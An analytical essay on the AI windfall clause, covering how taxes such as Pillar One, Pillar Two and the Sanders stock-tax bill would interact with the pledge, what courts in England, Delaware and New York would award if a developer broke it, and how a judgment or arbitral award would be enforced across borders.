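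O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively propose that an appropriate tax should replace the pledge. They would count a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy, but not a poorly thought-through national one. They concede that it would be very difficult to write this distinction into the contract in advance. Instead, the signatory could petition an independent global body of legal and ethical experts, which would decide whether a given tax should replace all or part of the pledge.

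The experts would then face the same difficulty. Suppose the United States imposed a special tax on AI profits and spent a tenth of the revenue on poor countries. Some experts would call that a national tax with a foreign-aid program, and others a partial substitute for the pledge. The signatory's home government would want its own tax to qualify and might put pressure on the panel. The contract would also have to specify who appoints the experts, since the members of a panel chosen decades earlier might all have died.

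Full replacement would also give a signatory a reason to lobby for a weak global tax. A firm that earns 2% of GWP in a world economy of $110 trillion owes $230 billion under the pledge. If it paid $50 billion under a global tax that ended the pledge, it would save $180 billion. A credit would be safer, because the signatory would subtract the $50 billion from what it owes and pay the recipient the remaining $180 billion, so it would gain nothing from a weak tax. The pledge could limit the credit to the part of a tax that the government demonstrably spends abroad, which an accountant can check more easily than legitimacy.

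### What governments have agreed on

The global tax that O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind doesn't exist, and recent negotiations have not come close to creating it. The most ambitious attempt was Pillar One, a plan by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Under its main rule, if a corporate group had more than €20 billion of revenue, the countries where its customers live would have shared the right to tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue. A group with $400 billion of revenue and $160 billion of profit, roughly the size of Alphabet, would have had $30 billion of its profit reallocated to those countries.

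Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement* estimates that Pillar One would have affected about $200 billion of profits. Negotiators published a draft treaty in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline. International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals* reports that only one member objected to the treaty, over a related scheme for pricing routine sales and marketing work. But the United States could also block the treaty, because it could take effect only if the states that ratified it were home to about 60% of the affected groups, and nearly half of those groups are American.

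In March 2026 Rebecca Burch, a senior US Treasury official, told a European audience that Pillar One was not the framework for resuming talks, the accounting firm EY (2026) reported. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* (2026) describes the current discussions as a fresh exercise and calls their chances of success unclear. The finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, asked for a progress report by the end of 2026 and hoped by then for a "shared understanding" of the challenges, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In late October, after more than a decade of talks, the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

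The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, has progressed much further. If a large group pays less than 15% on its profit in some country, governments can collect the difference. On $100 of profit taxed at 5%, they would collect another $10. The country where the profit arose can collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and after that other countries where the group operates. A payment under a windfall clause would not count toward the 15%, because it isn't a tax.

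The Biden administration helped broker the deal in 2021, and more than 65 countries have begun to apply it, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The Trump administration then threatened retaliatory taxes against countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the countries in the deal accepted a change that the Atlantic Council describes as an exemption for American multinationals. *Revived Digital Discussions?* (Herzfeld, 2026) explains that they did so because the United States already taxes the foreign profits of American groups, and the other countries now treat that tax as equivalent.

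The exemption is partial. Miller & Chevalier note that American groups must still comply for 2024 and 2025, and that countries' minimum taxes on profit earned within their borders remain relevant to these groups. An American developer with a lightly taxed Irish subsidiary can therefore still owe extra tax in Ireland. The exemption covers top-up taxes that a third country would charge on profit the developer earned elsewhere.

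Without Pillar One, several countries have kept their digital services taxes, which take a share of a company's revenue from local users. Britain introduced one in 2020, at 2% of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Nana Ama Sarfo, an editor at Tax Notes, points out that the Pillar One treaty would have required governments to repeal such taxes. The American government has said it is willing to act against countries that impose them.

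Digital services taxes, unlike income taxes, reduce what a signatory owes under a windfall clause, because companies record them as a cost before calculating pre-tax profit. If a signatory in the 20% band paid $10 billion in these taxes, it would owe the recipient $2 billion less. A government that switched from taxing profit to taxing revenue would collect part of its money at the recipient's expense. The contract could prevent this by adding such taxes back to profit, though signatories would object that they had already paid the money.

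The United Nations is negotiating a tax convention, partly because poorer countries felt they had little influence at the OECD. The United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025. The draft grants a right to tax to countries where companies create value, have their markets, generate revenue or do business. Alan Cole, an economist at the Tax Foundation, points out in Bloomberg Government's *UN Digital Tax Talks Are Unlikely to Succeed Where OECD Failed* (2026) that it doesn't say which country prevails when these differ. He expects each government to pick whichever principle suits it, so that countries tax the same cross-border profit twice.

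The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for the convention, is far more hopeful. Its *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) estimates that countries would collect $394 billion more a year if companies paid tax where they really do business. That estimate may be fair, but countries could collect the money only after agreeing on how to measure where a company really does business, and according to Cole, the draft has no rule for this.

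The latest round of talks, in Nairobi in December 2026, supports Cole's doubts. According to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running updates, African countries wanted a firm duty to adopt measures against harmful tax practices, rather than the draft's request that states explore them. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change. Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members, said that only states that explicitly agreed should have to modify their existing commitments. Any country that preferred the present rules could then keep its tax treaties unchanged.

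Governments have found it much easier to agree on how to measure profit than on how to divide it. A windfall clause needs only a group's total profit, so it can use the measurement rules that governments have largely settled. Pillar One and the minimum tax both start from a group's consolidated accounts, as O'Keefe and colleagues' clause does. Large groups also have to report their income and taxes country by country, and the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) reviews how 142 jurisdictions apply that rule. These reports are confidential, so a recipient would need a contractual right to copies.

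Even a finished Pillar One would not have replaced the pledge. It reallocates profit by sales, so most of the benefit goes to countries whose people can afford to buy a lot. Revenue from the minimum tax goes to the countries where groups book their profits or have their headquarters. Neither sends money to people because they are poor or because AI has taken their jobs.

### National claims on AI wealth

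While the international talks have stalled, American politicians have proposed to take a share of the AI companies directly. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for a one-time 50% tax that AI companies would pay in their own stock. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and a public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing. Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms weakens that obstacle, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

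The bill would not change the windfall payment itself, since handing over shares doesn't reduce a company's profit, but it would change who bears the cost. In the 20% band, with a full deduction, the company keeps $63.20 of each further $100 of profit. The fund would own half of that, leaving the other shareholders with $31.60. A $20 payment under the pledge costs shareholders $15.80 after tax relief. The fund would bear half of that, $7.90, and the Treasury would lose $4.20 in tax, so the American public would in effect pay $12.10 of every $20 that went to the recipient. If the fund's shares carried votes, it would have both a reason to resist the payments and some power to do so.

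PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that the bill would require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them. A windfall clause written for the undivided group would then have to bind both parts.

Sanders's argument for the bill supports a wider distribution than the bill provides. He reasons in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must therefore benefit humanity, but the fund would pay Americans. A $7 trillion fund comes to about $20,000 per American, or roughly $850 per person if shared worldwide.

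Companies would probably fight the tax in court. O'Keefe and colleagues expected that if an American government acquired shares in AI firms, it might have to pay compensation for taking private property. A government could try to avoid this by calling the measure a tax, but a court might not accept that a levy that takes half of a company is a tax.

President Trump's position is less definite. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that he said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that Trump also planned to meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public". His administration has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining and quantum computing companies, and in 2025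 he ordered plans for a national wealth fund. Economists on the left and right object that a government running a deficit would have to borrow to pay for such a fund. This objection is weaker if companies donate the shares.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Altman suggested each leading developer give the government a 5% stake. Tech Times reported that Anthropic was staying out of the public fund then under discussion. Anthropic later set up its own Public Benefit Fund.

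### Whether to rely on taxes or on a pledge

Taxes have three advantages over the pledge. Voters can remove the people who set taxes, whereas the public has no say in what a company and its chosen recipient agree. Taxes are compulsory, so they reach developers that would never sign a pledge. They also raise more. If the United States taxed the whole profit of the firm that earns 2% of GWP, it would collect about $420 billion after the deduction for gifts, compared with the $230 billion due under the pledge.

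Very little of that $420 billion would leave the country. Foreign aid took up about 1% of the federal budget before the 2025 cuts, and 1% of $420 billion is $4.2 billion. The pledge could send all $230 billion abroad if the recipient judged that best. This is the strongest reason to want a pledge as well as a tax, and it holds even if every government taxes AI profits competently.

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that a pledge can come earlier than a tax. A single board can sign a pledge while a windfall is still unlikely, but a new tax needs a legislature, and a firm that already has its windfall can spend heavily on lobbying against it. A legislature can also repeal a tax whenever its majority changes, while a signatory needs the recipient's consent to end the contract. The advantage of speed is still theoretical, because no developer is known to have signed a windfall clause, while dozens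 of countries have enacted minimum taxes since the proposal was published.

The events of 2026 also complicate the claim that firms will sign to reduce political risk. Companies responded to talk of public stakes with their own offers, and Zuckerman suspects that they wanted insurance against regulation and competition. But Altman's reported offer was to the American government, which has the most power over OpenAI. A developer that mainly fears Washington gets more protection from giving to the American government than from a global pledge. A global pledge would be more useful with foreign governments, which might otherwise respond to an American windfall by raising digital services taxes.

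## What a court would order if a firm broke the pledge

A signatory can break the pledge by refusing to pay after a windfall, or by disposing of the technology before it produces one. A reader of Bridge's introductory post pointed out that a court might treat these breaches differently. If the firm refuses to pay, anyone can calculate what the recipient is owed from the profit in its accounts. If it has disposed of the technology, the recipient has lost only a chance of future money, and someone has to estimate what that chance was worth.

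A Delaware case about an experimental drug involved both kinds of breach. In 2018 Alexion bought the drug's developer, Syntimmune, for $400 million and promised Syntimmune's shareholders up to $800 million more if the drug reached eight milestones. The drug reached the first, worth $130 million, but Alexion denied this and didn't pay. Alexion also ended the program, although it had promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones. The trial judge first awarded the $130 million in full. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Zurn, 2025), she then awarded $180.9 million for the other seven milestones, 27% of the $670 million they were worth.

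### A windfall already in the accounts

In English law, a claim in debt is a claim for a fixed sum that has fallen due. Bridge left such claims out of his analysis of English remedies because he thought a windfall payment would always be too speculative. But the payment is speculative only until the windfall occurs. If the firm then owes $250 billion on the year's profit, the recipient can sue for that sum without proving any loss. Courts in Delaware and New York would also order the firm to pay the whole sum.

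The signatory can still delay payment by disputing the profit figure. Syntimmune's shareholders first sued in 2020, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca's Alexion loses $130M to Syntimmune shareholders in post-merger payment suit*. The $130 million fell due in October 2022, and in August 2026 the court was still settling how much interest Alexion owed on it (Zurn 2026, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*). A windfall clause needs an interest rate on late payments that is high enough to make delay unattractive. A firm that earns 20% a year on its capital and pays 8% on the late sum gains $30 billion for each year it withholds $250 billion.

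### When breaking the promise pays

A firm commits an efficient breach when it breaks a contract because the expected penalty costs less than keeping it. Breaking the pledge pays if

chance of losing × award + legal and reputational costs < sum owed.

Suppose a signatory owes $250 billion, has a 50% chance of losing in court, and would have to pay $100 billion if it lost. The expected award is $50 billion, so the firm gains by breaking the pledge unless its legal and reputational costs exceed $200 billion. The table compares that example with three others. In the last two, the firm sells its technology when it has a 10% chance of later owing $250 billion, so the pledge has an expected cost of $25 billion.

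| Breach | Cost of keeping the promise | Chance of losing | Award | Expected award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $250 billion | 50% | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Refusing to pay a windfall already in the accounts | $250 billion | 95% | $250 billion | $237.5 billion |
| Early sale, judge values the chance correctly | $25 billion | 50% | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Early sale, judge puts the chance at 1% | $25 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |

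Bridge concludes that a rational developer will usually default, because paying is certain while defaulting brings only a chance of having to pay the same amount or less. He acknowledges leaving out reputation and political risk. The same reasoning would give every borrower a reason to default, yet large companies nearly always pay debts they plainly owe. Refusing to pay one debt can make their other loans fall due at once, and interest and legal fees quickly use up the small saving in the second row. The comparison is much more worrying for an early sale, where the recipient may lose the case or never learn that it has a case.

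Damages can't fully remove that temptation, because courts in all three jurisdictions award them to compensate for a breach of contract and don't normally add a punishment. To deter a firm that has an even chance of escaping, the award would have to be twice the recipient's loss.

In rare cases a court will instead take away what the firm gained from the breach. The House of Lords did so in *Attorney General v Blake* (2001), after a former spy broke his contract by publishing his memoirs. The American *Restatement (Third) of Restitution* allows this remedy for deliberate, profitable breaches when damages would be inadequate. A secret sale of windfall technology might qualify, but a recipient can't count on it.

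### What a lost chance is worth in England

Damages in English law aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Bridge sees two obstacles for a recipient. The recipient can recover only losses of a kind both sides could have expected when they signed, and a court will ignore a merely speculative chance. Bridge wrote as a law student and advised anyone drafting a clause to get a barrister's opinion, so both points are worth checking against the cases.

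The rule on expected losses, which comes from *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), shouldn't cause much trouble, because both sides would expect a breach of a windfall clause to result in lost windfall payments. Bridge made this point in reply to a reader's question.

Speculation is the more serious problem. Bridge fears that a judge would find it outlandish that a company was about to earn more than 1% of world output until the company had actually earned that much. He adds that the recipient would have to prove a highly technical forecast on the balance of probabilities, using records that the developer controls.

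The recipient must prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, but it can recover damages for losing a chance well below 50%. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theater manager failed to give one of fifty finalists a fair opportunity to compete for twelve acting jobs. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld her award of £100. Courts have since required a "real or substantial" chance. A 10% chance of $250 billion should pass that test, although a skeptical judge might put the chance at 1% or zero.

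If the technology had produced a windfall by the time of the trial, an English judge may be able to use the actual figures instead of a forecast. English courts usually value a loss at the date of the breach, but they take later events into account. In *The Golden Victory* (2007), a firm that had hired a ship returned it almost four years early. War then broke out in the Gulf, which would have allowed the firm to cancel anyway, and the House of Lords awarded nothing for the period after the war began. The UK Supreme Court approved this approach in *Bunge v Nidera* (2015). A recipient with a deed has twelve years to sue, so it could wait to see whether a windfall came, but it would get nothing if the technology had failed by the time of the trial.

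A newer decision is less helpful. In the UK Supreme Court's *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025), buyers of three ships had to pay deposits into special accounts. The accounts were never opened because the buyers, in breach of contract, didn't supply the documents needed to open them. The sellers claimed the deposits as a debt, arguing that when a buyer blocks a condition, the condition should be treated as met. The court rejected that argument and held that the sellers could claim only damages, which the buyers said would be zero because the ships had risen in value.

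If a signatory prevented its own windfall by selling its technology in breach of the pledge, the recipient could not sue as if the profit had arrived. But the UK Supreme Court left room for contracts that provide otherwise, so the clause could count the buyer's later profits as the signatory's own after such a sale.

### How Delaware and New York value the same chance

American courts usually accept the argument that failed in *King Crude*, that a condition counts as met if a party's own breach helped prevent it. In *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021), a buyer's breach helped cause its loan financing to fall through, and a Delaware judge treated the financing condition as met. This rule is less useful for a windfall clause, because even if a court treats the firm as having made a profit, it still has to decide how large the profit was.

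The Alexion case is more relevant because its judge valued the chances directly. Zurn held that the shareholders had suffered an injury if each milestone had any chance above zero, provided they could prove this with reasonable certainty. She multiplied each payment by its probability and then discounted it for the time until it would have arrived. On one set of Alexion's internal estimates, the drug had a 30% chance of approval for one disease and a 34% chance for another. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one approval was

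0.30 + 0.34 − (0.30 × 0.34) = 53.8%.

The $150 million due on the first approval was therefore worth about $81 million before discounting. Alexion cut both estimates to 10% after new trial data, shortly before it ended the program. With those estimates, the chance of that payment would be 19% and its value $28.5 million. So a recipient would want copies of a developer's forecasts from well before any breach, when the developer had less reason to be pessimistic.

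In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed a larger award against Johnson & Johnson, which had bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, and failed to pursue its milestones as promised. The court largely upheld damages of more than $1 billion, according to *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026). Selendy Gay (2026), the winning side's law firm, calls the final judgment of about $811 million the largest of its kind in Delaware's history.

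The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the trial judge in that case had weighted the missed payments by the odds the parties gave them when they made the deal. That worked because the robots were already close to market, but a windfall clause may be decades old by the time of a breach. If the odds of a $250 billion payment were 1% at signing and 30% at the breach, the award would be $2.5 billion using the signing date and $75 billion using the breach date. The contract should specify that the odds are measured at the date of the breach.

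A recipient also has to show that the contract forbade what the firm did. Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed $300 million of the award because of the contract's wording. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, LeGrow (2026) wrote that the implied duty of good faith doesn't cover a risk the parties could have anticipated, even an unlikely one. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 about sales to firms outside the clause, so a recipient couldn't call such a sale unforeseeable. Buyers do win these cases. In March 2026 a Delaware judge held that Astellas, another drug company, did not owe $115 million in milestone payments, according to Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026).

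Milestone payments are also easier to value than a windfall, because each is a fixed sum that either falls due or doesn't. Under a windfall function the sum rises with profit, so the court has to estimate the probability of each level of profit. For example, a 5% chance of owing $100 billion and a 5% chance of owing $400 billion are together worth $25 billion. Zurn contrasted her case with *Holland Loader v. FLSmidth* (2019), in which the payment was a percentage of sales. A federal appeals court in New York upheld a ruling in that case that the seller hadn't proved, with reasonable certainty, that there would have been any sales.

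New York courts are wary of forecasts about untested businesses. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), a company had a twenty-year contract to manage a domed stadium that the county never built. The company presented detailed expert projections of its lost profits, but the state's highest court rejected them as too speculative. A developer would surely cite *Kenford* against any forecast of profits larger than any company has ever made. Under *Schonfeld v. Hilliard* (2000), a federal appeal applying New York law, a claimant may instead recover what a buyer would have paid for the lost right. The recipient would then need evidence of a market price, but nobody has ever traded a claim to a windfall.

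### Ordering the firm to keep its promise

Because damages for a lost chance are so uncertain, a recipient would often prefer specific performance, a court order requiring the signatory to do what it promised. According to Bridge, an English court would refuse to order this if the recipient gave nothing for the promise, if damages would be adequate, or if the order would make the signatory break a contract with an honest third party.

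The parties can easily fix the lack of consideration with a token payment. In *Mountford v Scott* (1975), a homeowner sold an option on his house for £1, and the Court of Appeal ordered him to honor it. The recipient should still provide something more substantial, since the court may refuse to make such an order if it thinks the claimant has behaved unfairly.

It is harder to say whether damages are adequate, because a windfall clause is a promise to pay money, and courts usually award damages when such promises are broken. But in *Beswick v Beswick* (1968), a coal merchant had transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week and stopped after one payment. The House of Lords ordered the nephew to keep paying, because damages would have been tiny and unjust. A recipient facing decades of annual payments could make a similar argument. The firm would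 cite O'Keefe and colleagues, who call the loss of windfall profits purely monetary and "classically inappropriate for injunctive relief". They were explaining why shareholders couldn't stop the payments, but the same reasoning could prevent the recipient from getting an order against the firm.

Bridge suggests a term naming specific performance as the main remedy. He doubts that English judges would follow it but would include it anyway, partly as a bluff. The Court of Appeal held in *Quadrant v Hutchison* (1991) that a contract can't take away a judge's discretion over this remedy. Such a term has more effect in Delaware, where judges often accept the parties' agreement that damages would be inadequate. In *Snow Phipps*, the court ordered the buyer to complete its $550 million purchase of a cake-decorating business. New York law can lead to the same result. A Delaware judge applied it in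 2001 when he ordered Tyson Foods to complete its takeover of the meatpacker IBP.

Those orders each required one transaction, but no court is likely to order a developer to keep developing AI for twenty years. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused even to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, because it didn't want judges to supervise a business. A court is more likely to order a developer not to sell the technology. English courts readily stop a party from doing what it has promised not to do, as long as the claimant applies in time. Bridge thinks claimants would rarely be in time, because a developer can transfer its rights instantly. The thirty days' notice proposed earlier would largely solve that problem if the firm gives notice, but not if it sells in secret.

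### When the technology belongs to an honest buyer

If a signatory sells the technology to a buyer who acted in good faith, English courts generally won't order it to break that contract, so the recipient could claim only damages. An English court can undo a sale meant to harm creditors, but only if the price was significantly too low, and anyone who later buys the technology honestly from the first buyer is protected. Bridge rightly considers sales to honest buyers a very serious weakness, and a developer might not even realize what it was selling.

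Publicity can reduce the danger, because a buyer that knows a sale would break the pledge isn't innocent, and the recipient could sue it for inducing the breach. English courts have allowed such claims since *Lumley v Gye* (1853), and American law has a similar one. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.5 billion for taking over Getty Oil after Getty had agreed to a deal with Pennzoil. Texaco went bankrupt and settled for $3 billion. A buyer that remembered this case would be reluctant to ignore a well-known pledge. The claim requires a breach, however, so the pledge must forbid the sale.

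Bridge also mentions, but does not explore, a trust that would give the recipient a share of the technology as soon as the developer created it. The recipient could then claim that share from whoever bought the technology. The claim works against a buyer who knew of the trust or received the technology as a gift, but an honest buyer who pays and gets full legal title generally takes the technology free of the trust. The trust would also have to specify which systems it covered, and it may not be possible to know which model will produce the windfall. Covering a small share of every model avoids that problem, but the developer would then need the recipient's cooperation to grant ordinary licenses.

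A registered security interest, similar to a mortgage, would be more practical. The public record would warn buyers of the recipient's claim on the developer's models. The recipient could let the developer license the models freely but keep its claim if the developer sold them outright. Lenders would want to rank ahead of the recipient, and the recipient could probably agree, since the main purpose of the security interest would be to warn buyers.

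### Agreeing on the damages in advance

The parties could also ask named experts to value the lost chance, and courts rarely overturn such a decision. Bridge proposed this but noted that the developer would want skeptics on the panel, that forecasters disagree widely about AI, and that the developer would know more than any of them. A firm could still breach whenever it thought the experts' estimate was too low. Using the developer's own earlier forecasts would narrow the gap between the experts' estimate and the firm's. The recipient could also commission a valuation of its right every year. Syntimmune's largest former shareholder commissioned one soon after the sale, and Zurn considered it alongside Alexion's estimates.

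Bridge also proposes a clause in which both sides agree that a windfall is not remote speculation. English courts hold parties to agreed statements, even untrue ones, but Bridge thinks they would probably strike this one down as a penalty because it could lead to colossal damages. They seem unlikely to do so, since the statement doesn't fix any sum and the court would still award only what it thought the chance was worth. The stronger objection is that the clause adds little, because a judge could accept that a windfall was possible and still put the chance at a tenth of one percent.

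A term fixing the sum owed on breach would avoid the forecast. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), an English court strikes down such a term only if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. Judges are reluctant to find this when both sides had lawyers. Delaware courts ask whether the loss was hard to estimate and the sum reasonable, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a $550 million merger fee on that basis in *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997). New York courts also require the sum to be reasonably proportionate to the probable loss, and in 2020 the state's highest court refused to enforce a sum several times what a former tenant still owed. Singapore's courts kept the older English test, under which the sum must be a genuine estimate of the loss.

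A percentage of the sale price should pass all of these tests more easily than a fixed dollar amount. The 10% charge suggested earlier for deals like Groq's would roughly match the loss when a windfall is still unlikely. Once the chance of success reaches about 10%, the ordinary payment on the sale already covers the loss, so the charge should count toward that payment instead of adding to it. A larger possible windfall would require a higher percentage.

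All of these terms depend on evidence, and Bridge doubts that a developer would accept close monitoring. A developer might agree to something narrower, such as depositing its board's profit forecasts and any outside valuations with an accounting firm that would release them only in a dispute. Courts can also count missing evidence against a firm that withholds it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a jeweler refused to produce the stones he had kept from a ring found by a chimney sweep's boy, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. In *Siga v. PharmAthene* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that doubts about the amount of damages could be resolved against a firm whose deliberate breach had made that amount uncertain.

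### Whether the problem extends beyond England

Bridge concluded that the clause "probably" has a remedies problem, at least in England, and expected much the same problem in other common-law countries. He is too pessimistic about cases where the windfall is already in the accounts, because a court would order the firm to pay. He also underestimates how willing English judges are to award damages for the loss of a small chance. But his conclusion holds in England for a breach before the windfall, and it is probably even more accurate in New York, where *Kenford* makes an unprecedented profit very hard to prove.

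Bridge's analysis fits Delaware least well because it predates decisions in which Delaware judges awarded hundreds of millions of dollars for milestones that no one had reached. Those cases concerned drugs and surgical robots, where long records of success and failure help in estimating the odds. No comparable record exists for a trillion-dollar AI profit. The decisions still make Delaware law the better choice for a recipient, while a developer that wanted to keep its options open would ask for New York law.

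## Enforcing the pledge across borders

A developer can incorporate in Delaware, sign its pledge under English law, agree to settle disputes in Singapore and keep most of its cash in Ireland. Delaware law determines whether the directors could sign the pledge, and English law determines what it means and whether it binds. A court or tribunal in Singapore, called the forum, hears the dispute and decides who wins. Irish courts decide whether the recipient can collect the cash held in Ireland.

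Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls* sorts nine legal questions by whether they depend on the contract's governing law or on the law of the developer's home country.

| Depends on the governing law | Depends on the home country's law |
|---|---|
| What can a court award for a breach? | Did the directors breach their duties by signing? |
| Does the contract include an implied duty of good faith? | Are there limits on the size or kind of donations? |
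| Did the recipient give good consideration? | Can the company pay dividends first? |
| Does the promise bind if the recipient gave nothing? | Can the company easily issue new shares? |
| | Does the pledge break competition law? (usually) |

Bridge thinks the clause's prospects improve modestly if the developer doesn't automatically choose its home law, since the parties could then look for a suitable one. This helps only with the issues in the left-hand column. A Cayman company can adopt Canadian law on good faith, but Cayman law still governs its directors' duties.

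Remedies also depend partly on which court hears the case. An English judge hearing a case under Delaware law would assess damages by Delaware's rules, but English procedure would limit the judge's power to order the developer to fulfil the pledge.

### One claim in three countries

Suppose a Delaware developer makes a pledge to a Swiss foundation. The contract is under English law and gives the English courts the exclusive right to hear disputes. The developer refuses to pay $20 billion that is due, and its cash is in Ireland.

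The foundation sues in London. The developer agreed to that court, so it can't object that it does no business in England. If the foundation shows a real risk that the developer will move its money out of reach, the judge can freeze up to $20 billion of its assets worldwide. The judge then decides under English law whether the sum is due, and hears expert evidence on Delaware law if the developer argues that its directors had no authority to sign.

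The English judgment has no force in Ireland until an Irish court recognizes it. A treaty, the 2005 Hague Convention, requires the Irish court to do so without retrying the case, unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as fraud or a failure to notify the developer of the lawsuit. Once the court recognizes the judgment, the foundation can collect from the developer's Irish bank accounts like any local creditor.

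This works only if the developer itself owns the accounts. Ecuadorian villagers who held a $9.5 billion judgment against Chevron tried to collect it from Chevron Canada, an indirect subsidiary. The Ontario Court of Appeal refused in 2018 because the subsidiary was a separate company that owed them nothing. The foundation could instead seize the developer's shares in its Irish subsidiary and sell them, but that would be slow. A guarantee from the subsidiary would let the foundation claim the subsidiary's cash directly.

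When no suitable treaty applies, creditors can spend years seeking enforcement in one country after another. The blog Conflict of Laws describes attempts to enforce a $740 million American default award. An attempt in Turkey failed over venue, and in October 2025 Malta's Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to enforce the award.

### Court judgments under the Hague conventions

Two Hague conventions cover foreign court judgments, and the New York Convention of 1958 covers awards made by arbitrators, the private judges that parties can appoint by contract. The table shows which of these three treaties the main jurisdictions had joined by mid-2026, according to the records of HCCH, the international body that drafted the two Hague conventions.

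| | Choice of court (2005) | Judgments (2019) | Arbitral awards (1958) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since 2015 | In force since 2023, except in Denmark | All member states |
| United Kingdom | In force since 2015 | In force since July 2025 | Yes |
| Singapore | In force since 2016 | Not signed | Yes |
| United States | Signed 2009, not ratified | Signed 2022, not ratified | Yes, for commercial disputes |
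| China | Signed 2017, not ratified | Not signed | Yes, for commercial disputes |

The 2005 convention applies when the parties gave one country's courts the exclusive right to hear their dispute. The 2019 convention also covers judgments under clauses that allow a choice of courts, and many judgments where the contract named no court, according to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025). Both conventions apply to "civil or commercial matters", so a charitable promise can qualify even if it isn't commercial.

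Because a pledge may last decades, the dates on which the conventions take effect matter. The 2019 convention applies only if the lawsuit began after the convention was in force in both countries, as the law firm Stephens Scown explains. The 2005 convention applies only if the parties chose the court after the convention took effect in that court's country. If a pledge names the New York courts today and the United States ratifies the 2005 convention in 2032, the convention will not cover that choice of court. The parties should therefore agree to renew the choice after any ratification.

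American courts can enforce foreign judgments without either Hague convention. State law has long governed this, according to Conflict of Laws, and most states have adopted uniform rules under which courts would normally enforce an English money judgment. The missing ratification does more harm to American judgments abroad. Neither convention applies to a Delaware judgment in Ireland or England, so the recipient would have to rely on each country's older and less certain rules. A recipient that expects to collect abroad therefore has good reason to avoid an American court as the main forum.

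### Arbitral awards and the word "commercial"

More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards without checking whether the arbitrators got the facts or the law right. Courts can refuse if, for example, the arbitration agreement was invalid, a party had no chance to present its case, or a court at the seat (the legal home of the arbitration) set the award aside. Because the treaty covers the United States, China and Europe, arbitration is the better choice for a pledge that may have to be enforced almost anywhere.

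The seat of the arbitration shouldn't be in the developer's home country. In 2011 Antrix, the Indian government's satellite company, canceled a contract with the startup Devas after the government decided it needed the radio spectrum itself. Arbitrators sitting in New Delhi awarded Devas $562.5 million in 2015, but a Delhi court set the award aside in 2022. Devas has continued to pursue Antrix in the United States, but Indian courts would have found it much harder to undo an award from a neutral seat.

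A court can also refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy, and the Hague conventions have a similar exception. In *Parsons & Whittemore v. RAKTA* (1974), an American contractor had abandoned a paper mill in Egypt around the time of the 1967 war and argued that American foreign policy excused it. The federal appeals court in New York enforced the Egyptian company's award. It limited the exception to violations of "the forum state's most basic notions of morality and justice" and held that a diplomatic quarrel did not qualify. Enforcing a promise to give money to the world's poor is unlikely to violate those notions, even if the government would rather keep the money at home.

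The commercial limit is a greater risk for a windfall clause. The convention lets a state limit its application to disputes that the state's own law considers commercial, and the United States, China and India have all done so. In 1993 Tunisia's highest court refused to enforce an award over architects' work because Tunisian law did not class that work as commercial. A developer could argue that a gift is even less commercial than an architect's contract.

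American courts would probably reject that argument, since they read the word broadly and have applied it even to sailors' employment contracts. In 1987, China's Supreme People's Court issued a list of examples that includes sales, leases and technology transfers but not gifts. The list is not exhaustive, so the question is open in China.

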